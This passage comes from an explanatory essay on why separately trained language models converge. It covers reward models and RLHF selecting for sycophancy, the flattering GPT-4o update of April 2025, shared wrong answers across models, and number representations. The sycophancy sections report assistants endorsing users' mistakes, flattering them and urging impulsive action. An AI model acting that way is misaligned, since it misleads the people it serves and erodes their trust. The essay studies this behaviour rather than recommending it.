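| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. For invalid moral claims, some datasets favor agreement and others favor disagreement, so two companies that both train on "human preferences" may apply different selection pressures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn from appropriate agreement that agreement is rewarded in general, but they didn't train a model on these datasets to test this.

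Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2. For 266 misconceptions, they compared answers that endorsed the user's mistake with answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Ordinary endorsements may outscore corrections much less often.

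Optimizing answers for this reward had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers followed the user's guesses less and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. But over the course of its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 came to repeat users' mistakes and give biased feedback more often. It was already sycophantic when that stage began. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out. This is probably right, but the reward could have failed to remove sycophancy without selecting for it.

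### The change in agreement as a covariance

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the selection hypothesis as a formula. RLHF normally aims to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started, usually the SFT checkpoint. An idealised version of this training has an exact solution. Each answer *y* gets a selection weight

*w*(*y*) = exp(β*r*(*y*)),

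where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training pursues it. (These selection weights are separate from the adjustable numbers inside the model.) The new probability of an answer is its old probability times *w*, divided by the average selection weight *w̄* so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Let *g* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The rate of agreement is then the average of *g*. Before training it is E[*g*], and after training it is E[*gw*]/*w̄*, where both averages are over the starting model's answers. Subtracting gives

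change in agreement = (E[*gw*] − E[*g*]*w̄*)/*w̄* = Cov(*g*, *w*)/*w̄*.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the starting model already gives, agreement goes with a higher selection weight.

This has the form of an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. If *z* is a trait, *w* is an individual's number of offspring and Δ*z* is the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's, then

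*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w*Δ*z*].

When offspring match their parents, the last term is zero, and dividing by *w̄* leaves the formula for RLHF, with answers in place of organisms. Shapira and colleagues don't draw this parallel, but it is exact in their idealised case. In real training, however, adjusting a model to favour one answer also changes its answers to other requests, so agreement may spread to requests where it was never rewarded. Price's last term would have to account for these side effects.

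Suppose a starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers. Agreeing answers have a selection weight of 1.5, and corrections have a weight of 1, so the average weight is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.15. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance between behaviour and weight is the rate times one minus the rate times the difference in average weight, which here is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105. Dividing this by the average weight of 1.15 gives a rise of 0.091, so training raises agreement from 30% to about 39%. Doubling β squares the weight of agreeing answers, from 1.5 to 2.25, and raises agreement to 49%.

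If the starting model never agrees or always agrees, the covariance is zero and nothing changes, however large the reward for agreement. Selection needs existing variation, though a little can be enough. In the earlier invented example, two companies' models gave in 4% of the time before post-training and 40% afterwards. Selection alone could produce that rise if agreeing answers had 16 times the weight of corrections.

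The formula does not depend on why agreeing answers score well, so agreement can also spread because raters reward a trait that often accompanies it, such as warmth.

Shapira and colleagues also show that stronger training can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth, which is outstanding, earns 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. With weak training (β = 0.1), the average selection weight is 1.11 for agreement and 1.06 for correction, so agreement spreads. With β = 1, the weights are 2.7 and 15.7, so correction spreads instead because of the outstanding answers.

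Similarly, a reward model trained on raters' choices can give correcting answers a higher average reward than agreeing ones, even when raters choose agreement more often. If the model fits their choices exactly, agreement gets the higher average reward only when its average log-odds of being chosen over correction are positive. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer with probability 0.6 in nine comparisons out of ten, but with probability 0.01 in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. They then choose agreement 54% of the time, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.1, so correction gets the higher average reward.

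Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy if the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because a rater who shares the error in a prompt will mistake agreement for accuracy. Chatbot Arena's users show a large preference for answers that agree with invalid moral claims, which fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the result to test it.

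### Testing the predictions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models trained on human choices favour agreement with the user. They used prompts in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most.

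Even that minority may be an overestimate. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, and acknowledge that the agreeing answers may have scored well because of their encouraging style. Also, in about 1,800 of the roughly 8,300 prompts, the user suggests the *correct* answer, so agreeing is not a failure.

They then tested whether selection changes behaviour in the predicted direction. A separate SFT model generated several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of candidates, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had outscored correction, and less sycophantic on the others. This result partly follows from the setup, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. It is more informative that a gap measured on one model's answers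 predicted how sycophancy changed in another's.

Changing only the reward is a better test of cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that they trained by reinforcement learning on scores from an AI judge. In each of 20 pairs of training runs, the judge's rubric emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony in one run and favoured the opposite in the other. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics, and the request it was given didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

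By the end of training, the run that emphasised the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs, averaging 39.9% against 36.9% for the other run. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to nearly 3 points after 1,000, as selection would predict. Ancestry can't explain the gap, since both runs in every pair started from the same weights. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched 3,602 values for ones likely to favour sycophancy. When they tried 20 values chosen at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement in some pairs and reduced it in others. The experiment shows that a well-meant reward can select for agreement, but not how often companies' rewards do.

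Shapira and colleagues cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. When they used the corrected reward to choose among candidate answers, the chosen answers were less sycophantic. In the worked example, a penalty that reduced the weight of agreeing answers from 1.5 to 1 would have kept agreement at 30%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A change in reward also preceded the best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began replacing it with an earlier version three days later.

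OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. This fits the selection hypothesis well, since users' approval gained influence over training and the model became more agreeable.

The update was a natural experiment similar to Endler's transfer of guppies to pools without predators, and the rollback would be like moving them back. The two versions served the same product's users within days of each other, so the difference in behaviour very probably came from something in the update rather than from a change in the users or their questions.

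But the update changed several things at once. *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI thinks its efforts to improve the use of feedback, memory and fresher data could together have contributed to the sycophancy. Memory lets ChatGPT use information about the user, which can increase agreement without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, including GPT-4o, by an average of 7 percentage points.

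It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how it teaches its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the later account to mean that OpenAI had used them as an additional reward for the first time.

The rollback reversed all the changes together, so it can't show which of them contributed to the flattery. The missing control is a version with the same memory and fresher data but without the thumbs ratings. If that version had flattered users just as much, the ratings would not have been the cause.

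### Answers, versions and products

Whatever had made the update sycophantic, OpenAI's decision to release it was also a form of selection, based partly on user approval. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but users responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that these results persuaded the company to launch.

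Approval can therefore select among answers during training, among model versions when a developer decides what to release, and among products when people decide which assistant to use. At each level, approval would select for sycophancy only if people prefer sycophantic answers.

Cheng and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model.

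In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. On a seven-point scale, people who had discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments support the claim that sycophancy itself wins approval, at least in personal conflicts, better than the preference datasets do.

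A modest preference of this kind could matter a great deal during training, where a reward can act on many thousands of answers and small differences accumulate. A developer choosing which version to release has far fewer candidates. GPT-4o had received five major updates by May 2025 (Willison, 2025), so chance and the company's other priorities had more influence on which traits survived. But choosing by approval can favour a sycophantic version even if it learned the behaviour entirely from SFT. If several companies chose releases this way, the result would be common selection, even if their training rewards were very different.

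At the level of products, sycophancy would spread if people moved from franker assistants to more flattering ones, even if no company changed its model. The evidence for this is the weakest of the three. Cheng and colleagues measured people's stated willingness to return, but didn't ask anyone to choose between the two models. Approval can also change over time. Users liked the GPT-4o update well enough in A/B tests, but many complained after its release, and OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

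### Why the preference stage may add so little

If training on approval selects for sycophancy, models should become more sycophantic when preference training begins. Yang and colleagues tested models at each stage of training and found that sycophancy often didn't rise at this point, and that most of the increases were small.

The covariance formula suggests two reasons why the effect might be small. First, a model's answers may vary too little before this stage. One of the models, SmolLM3, already sided with the user 91.8% of the time on the opinion test. A selection weight of 1.5, which raised agreement from 30% to 39% in the worked example, would raise it only to 94.4%. Second, the reward may favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. If agreement outscores correction on a third of prompts, sycophancy can grow on those prompts while the average stays the same or falls.

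Lack of variation can't explain all the results. When Yang and colleagues disputed the models' correct answers, the models gave in about 50% to 60% of the time after SFT, so the rate could have risen or fallen substantially. Preference optimization then made two of the three models give in less often. If the formula applies to these models, their preference data selected against giving in.

The three models are also a poor test of *human* approval, because AI models wrote or judged much of the preference data for at least one of them, OLMo 3. In a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues found that a separate dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, activated the models' internal direction for sycophancy less than either the SFT data or the preference data did. This is only weak evidence against human raters being the main source, since training on preferences depends on the contrast between preferred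 and rejected answers.

Approval may also have selected for sycophancy through the choice of SFT examples, not only through the training of assistants that wrote examples for other models. A developer can generate many answers, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest and use them for SFT. In a comparison of checkpoints, any sycophancy selected this way would then look like an effect of SFT. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because approval could have selected almost any sycophancy in model-written examples before SFT began.

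The evidence supports the narrower hypothesis that training on approval can increase agreement when a model's answers vary and the agreeing ones score higher. The rubric experiment showed this under controlled conditions. Approval could explain why different companies' assistants are alike only if each company's reward favoured agreement on similar kinds of request. Outside researchers could test this by using each company's reward model to score answers that agree with users and answers that correct them, as Shapira and colleagues did with public reward models, but companies usually keep theirs private.

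## The same wrong answers from different models

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, even if different companies built them. No company sets out to reward this, and training that scores answers for accuracy gives no credit for any wrong option. Raters' approval might explain why different models are all sycophantic, but shared wrong answers suggest how similar models can become without such a reward.

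Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the pattern on a large scale. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same option on the questions that both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being correct.

How often two models would pick the same wrong answer by chance depends on the number of options. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models choosing among them at random would agree one time in three. With ten options, they would agree one time in nine. The models' answers came from two public leaderboards. Every question on Stanford University's Helm has four options, while most questions on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, have ten.

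| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated any difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. This is weaker evidence than the leaderboards provide, because the researchers compared both models with the same human ratings, and any quirk in those ratings makes the models' errors look more alike.

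### Why ancestry is not enough

Kim and colleagues then estimated which characteristics of a pair of models predicted how often the two agreed. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Common descent probably explains some of the architecture effect, since many models on that leaderboard are modified versions of someone else's base model. On Helm, where the architecture was often unknown, sharing a company raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

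More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did, roughly six times the effect of coming from the same company. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points. The characteristics in the analysis explained 34% of the variation between pairs of models on Hugging Face, 61% on Helm and about 42% in the résumé data.

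Accuracy still mattered after the analysis accounted for company and architecture, which is hard to explain if models made the same mistakes only because they shared ancestors. But company and architecture may be poor records of ancestry. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, for example, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The two models may be related in some undocumented way, or the leaderboard may have recorded the answers wrongly. Hidden ancestry could explain the general pattern only if it were more common among accurate models. The pattern could also come from borrowing, through distillation from the same few strong teachers.

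Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would. If the models have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *k* options, the expected agreement is

*e* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1).

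The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers those where both happen to choose the same wrong option. If the observed agreement is *c*, the similarity score is

κ = (*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*),

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for complete agreement. Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions should agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 88%, κ is 0.067/0.187, or about 0.36. The full version uses the probabilities that models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

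Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Most other similarity measures they tried gave the same result, but one based on the distance between the models' probabilities showed no clear trend. The study used models and questions from the same leaderboard as the Hugging Face result, so it isn't an independent replication. Helm provides better support for the trend.

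Agreement on errors can also rise with accuracy because of mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions, and 30 of them have the wrong option marked as correct. On the other 970, a model that doesn't know the answer picks one of the three wrong options at random. Two models that each know 60% of the answers both miss about 155 of these sound questions and agree on a third of those. The faulty questions raise the rate only slightly, so the pair agrees on 36% of all its shared errors. Two models that each know 95% of the answers both miss only two or three sound questions. But they are both marked wrong on nearly all the faulty ones, usually for giving the same true answer. This pair agrees on 89% of its shared "errors", even though the models have no shared tendency to make the same mistakes.

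Hard questions with one especially plausible wrong option could have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may choose ones closer to being right. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions, which counts against this explanation. However, they averaged over strong and weak models, which could hide an effect confined to the strong ones.

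### Favourite letters and near-duplicate models

Models may also agree because they favour the same answer letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shuffled the options of 48 graduate-level science questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini chose D only about 16% of the time, whatever D contained. The model gave the same answer in every arrangement for just 35% of the questions.

Ding also compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 of these questions. Because a model may favour certain answer letters, Ding used as a baseline the agreement that would result from shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions.

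| Claude model | Questions both models got wrong | Same wrong option | Share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. The models also tended to repeat these wrong answers when asked again, so they were not simply guessing. But the sample is very small, and the three comparisons use the same questions and closely related models. On one question, all four models chose D although the answer key listed B. Ding suspects that a minority of the questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct.

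In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if some models lacked knowledge that all those questions required. Ali gave 500 questions to 24 models from ten families. After Ali adjusted for overall skill, the largest remaining pattern followed the answer letters. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern stayed with the letters and barely followed the questions. Much of the pattern came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered A 81% of the time.

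Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. A marginal pattern remained, but it was no longer significant when Ali kept only one model from each set of near-duplicates, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In separate tests that ran one model many times, its answers to different questions tended to be right or wrong together only when every question in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in its prompt.

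These results don't refute those of Kim and colleagues, because Ali recorded only whether each answer was right, not which wrong option the model chose. A misconception shared by nearly all the models would also have looked like a hard question in this analysis. But the study shows how easily one odd model or a few closely related models can make it look as though models share gaps in knowledge.

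A preference for certain answer letters can't explain the errors models share on questions without options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on Fermi estimates, which are rough answers to questions such as how many piano tuners work in a city. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than between families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty reference answers were not the main cause of the shared errors.

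### Differences in writing that predict shared errors

If a company's name is a poor guide to a model's independence, the model's ordinary writing might be a better one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested this with 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a Grok model. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared the answers with a file-compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of answer *x*, and *xy* is the two answers joined together, their distance is

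(*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)))/max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

Suppose two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 180 bytes together. Their distance is (180 − 100)/120, or 0.67. If they shared no patterns, they would take 220 bytes together, and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the bytes within each answer. They kept only the part of the distance that they could not predict from the shuffled text, which reflects the order of the text.

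They then tested the same models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they used the wrong answers of the other 36 to estimate how often the pair's wrong answers would match by chance. This largely corrects for tempting options and faulty answer keys, which would make the other models agree as well.

Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer errors. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after corrections for accuracy and for similarity of meaning, but it was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance predicted. The chance calculation treats the two models' mistakes as independent, so part of that excess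 probably comes from questions that are hard for every model.

This helps in choosing models that are less likely to fail together, but it doesn't identify why models fail together. Two models could write differently because their weights, training text or post-training differ.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Models can also resemble one another when there is no wrong answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' messages, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. It measured similarity by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers. When asked to describe a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used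 the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". The paper suggests that shared data or model-written text might explain the similarity, but leaves the cause open.

Random pairs are a poor baseline because they usually answer different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one likening time to a river and another to a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what we would expect from two answers on the same topic with different ideas.

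Schaeffer and colleagues still found that pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original study's figure in this comparison came from repeated answers by the same model, so it isn't good evidence of similarity between models.

Their count of metaphors is better evidence of that. They asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Among 43 open models from the original study, the share was 90.2%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply have learned a popular metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received.

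### Misconceptions, faulty tests, constraint and benchmarks

Several explanations for sycophancy could also account for shared wrong answers. If models repeat a false claim from shared training text, the cause is borrowing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and it attributes these shared errors to shared misconceptions. But models can also choose the same wrong option when it doesn't appear in the training text, perhaps because it resembles the rule in better-known legal systems.

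Faulty questions and answer keys come under the shared-test explanation. They clearly account for some shared errors, but the audit of Fermi questions suggests they are not always the main cause. Using a model as the judge can have the opposite effect and hide shared errors. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after correcting for accuracy.

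Architecture is one possible constraint. Goel and colleagues compared several transformers, the usual architecture, with a model built on Mamba, which processes text differently. The base Mamba model resembled a transformer from the same Falcon family (0.06) more than it resembled Llama (0.02) or Mistral (0.01), which suggests that family matters more than architecture. After post-training, however, the Falcon transformer resembled Llama (0.17) more than it resembled the Falcon Mamba model (0.11). The evidence on architecture is therefore mixed, and it is thin because the comparison included only one Mamba model.

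The same comparison suggests that post-training is an important source of the similarity. The similarity between the Falcon and Llama transformers was 0.04 before post-training, about a quarter of its later value. Across the larger set of models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among post-trained models than among base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar example answers, which would count as borrowing.

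Common selection may also contribute, because companies compete on many of the same benchmarks. The benchmarks reward right answers, so they could spread a shared mistake only indirectly, for instance if models trained on practice questions learn a shortcut that usually works. If so, models should share more errors on famous benchmarks than on equally difficult new questions. The studies discussed here don't test this directly, but models also share many errors on Colombian law and Fermi estimates, which companies have probably optimized for less. Competition on benchmarks is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

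### A baseline for claims about selection

A count of shared failures means little without the number expected by chance. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models all gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about 12 questions if each had an error rate of 25%, or about 188 if each had an error rate of 50%.

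Chance is only the lowest baseline, because people may also make similar mistakes to one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research. The choice of questions affects such correlations, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

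A claim of common selection has to show that models are more alike in behaviour that is rewarded than in behaviour that nobody rewards. Biologists face the same requirement when control species share as many genetic changes as the species they are studying. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the leaderboard averages are 0.40 on Helm, calculated as (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), and 0.34 on Hugging Face. These are high levels of similarity in behaviour that no company wanted. For the Fermi estimates, the effective number of cases was just 1.65 for 30 answers from different models.

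These figures can't serve directly as a baseline for sycophancy, because they measure whether models make the same mistakes on the same questions, not whether companies' models flatter users at similar rates. A better baseline would come from the same models and similar questions. Researchers could compare pairs of models that both learned from users' ratings with pairs in which only one did. For each pair, they could measure how often both models give in to the user on the same questions, and how often both make the same mistakes when no user objects. If the pairs that share this training give in together more often but don't share more ordinary mistakes, that would be evidence of selection. If they do both more often, the models may simply be more closely related. The survey in which 11 assistants all affirmed users more than people did had no such control.

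This baseline could also be too strict, since some of the similarity in ordinary mistakes may come from similar rewards. Testing the base models on the same questions would show how much of that similarity existed before post-training.

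## How separately trained models come to represent numbers alike

Comparing finished models shows how alike they are, but rarely why. Training new models and changing one possible cause at a time tests this more directly. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for the way language models represent numbers, which is easier to measure than flattery, though it isn't a failure. The paper takes the term "convergent evolution" from biology and compares the models to vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes squid), which evolved eyes separately.

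### Numbers as repeating patterns

A language model stores a list of values, called an embedding, for each token. Some tokenizers have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. Nothing requires the embeddings of 7, 17 and 27 to have anything in common, but in many models some of the values rise and fall in a pattern that roughly repeats every 10 numbers. This periodic representation, with a period of 10, can carry information about remainders, since 7, 17 and 27 all leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. A pattern with a period of 2 can distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

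The Fourier transform measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. For *N* numbers with embeddings *e*(*n*), the strength at period *T* is the squared length of

*F* = (1/√*N*) Σ *e*(*n*) exp(−2π*in*/*T*).

When *T* is 2, the last factor is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so the sum is large if the two groups have consistently different values. A spike is a period that is much stronger than its neighbours.

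Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, as well as models with other architectures, such as Mamba. They also included GloVe and FastText, older systems that produce word embeddings but don't generate text. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

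### Why a spike may be useless

A spike doesn't guarantee that a model can use the pattern. Suppose each embedding is a single value, and two models assign the following values to the numbers from 0 to 9:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 | 30 | 31 | 40 | 41 |

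In both models the odd numbers are higher than the even ones by 1 on average, so the strength at period 2 is identical. In model A, a cut-off at 0.5 separates odd from even perfectly. In model B, odd and even numbers alternate along the scale, so no single cut-off classifies more than 6 of the 10 correctly. Fu and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a period and its harmonics have no strength, a linear classifier, which separates groups with straight boundaries, can't identify remainders after division by that period better than chance. But even when the strength is arbitrarily large, the classifier may do barely better than chance.

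They then trained models of roughly 300 million parameters from scratch on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, and tested whether a linear classifier could read remainders from the embeddings. The score corrects accuracy for chance, as Goel and colleagues' measure of agreement does, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The transformer scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10, so the classifier found the last digit about 87% of the time. Gated DeltaNet, a recent design that reads text in sequence while updating a memory, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older design of that kind, stayed at chance, even though its strength at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. As in model B, the embeddings of numbers sharing a remainder varied so much that the groups overlapped. The LSTM's result shows that spikes are unreliable evidence that a model has learned remainders,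 although earlier researchers had relied on them.

### Changing one cause at a time

Fu and colleagues tested the role of the data by changing the text, or how much of it the model could process at once, while keeping the transformer and its training method fixed.

| Change | Score for division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible to one another | 77.2 |
| Only 64 tokens visible at once, instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
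| No number visible to any other number | 45.0 |
| Only 2 tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers swapped with runs from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the usual frequencies | About 0 |

The spikes barely changed in any of these conditions. How often each number appears is therefore enough to produce spikes, but a usable code for remainders also depends on the nearby words and other numbers. The score fell gradually as the researchers removed different sources of information, so no single source accounts for the whole code.

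The architecture mattered too. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it, raised its score from chance to 85 for division by 2 and 39 for division by 10. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the model's weights, had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the architecture. Switching from the common AdamW to the newer Muon raised the transformer's score for division by 10 from 72 to 85 but lowered Mamba-2's from 80 to 77.

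Fu and colleagues tested the tokenizer's effect by training transformers only on addition. With six-digit sums, a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit chunks led to both the spikes and the usable code, while one that gave most numbers a single token led to neither. This seems to be because chunks force the model to work with remainders. To add the chunks 700 and 600, for example, the model has to write 300, the remainder when 1,300 is divided by 1,000, and carry 1. That remainder also determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000. With single tokens, the sum never wraps round like this. In a similar test with three-digit sums, what the model learned varied with the optimizer and the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

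Changing the number base gave the most informative result. A model trained on addition in base 10 learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, while one trained in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the model learned none. Fu and colleagues argue that the model can solve two smaller problems separately in bases 10 and 15 because each number splits into two factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), while 16 doesn't split this way. Three bases are too few to establish this. If they are right, a model trained in base 12 (3 × 4) should learn a usable code, and one trained in base 9 should not.

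These experiments are good evidence of constraint. The models trained on addition weren't trained on human writing, so they serve as an outgroup, and they still learned the periods 2, 5 and 10 when the task was in base 10. Changing the base also changed the periods, which shared ancestry wouldn't explain. But the number system can't be the only influence. Eight released models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, all had nearly perfect codes for 2, 5 and 10. Seven of them were at or near chance for division by 7, a number with no special place in base 10, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.

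### What the shared pattern conceals

Bats fly with skin stretched between their fingers and birds fly with feathers, so a biologist who knew only that both have wings would know little about how either wing works. Similarly, a model trained on prose and a model trained on sums can both learn a code for remainders, but in different ways. The LSTM differs more, because it has the same spikes as the transformer but can't use them for the same purpose. Two assistants that both say "You're right, I apologise" may also have little else in common.

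Fu and colleagues treat the shared training data as an environment that exerts pressure on each model. This analogy fits the usable code, which a model has to learn from the contexts in which numbers appear. It fits the spikes less well, because they are already present in the number counts and a model could simply reproduce them.

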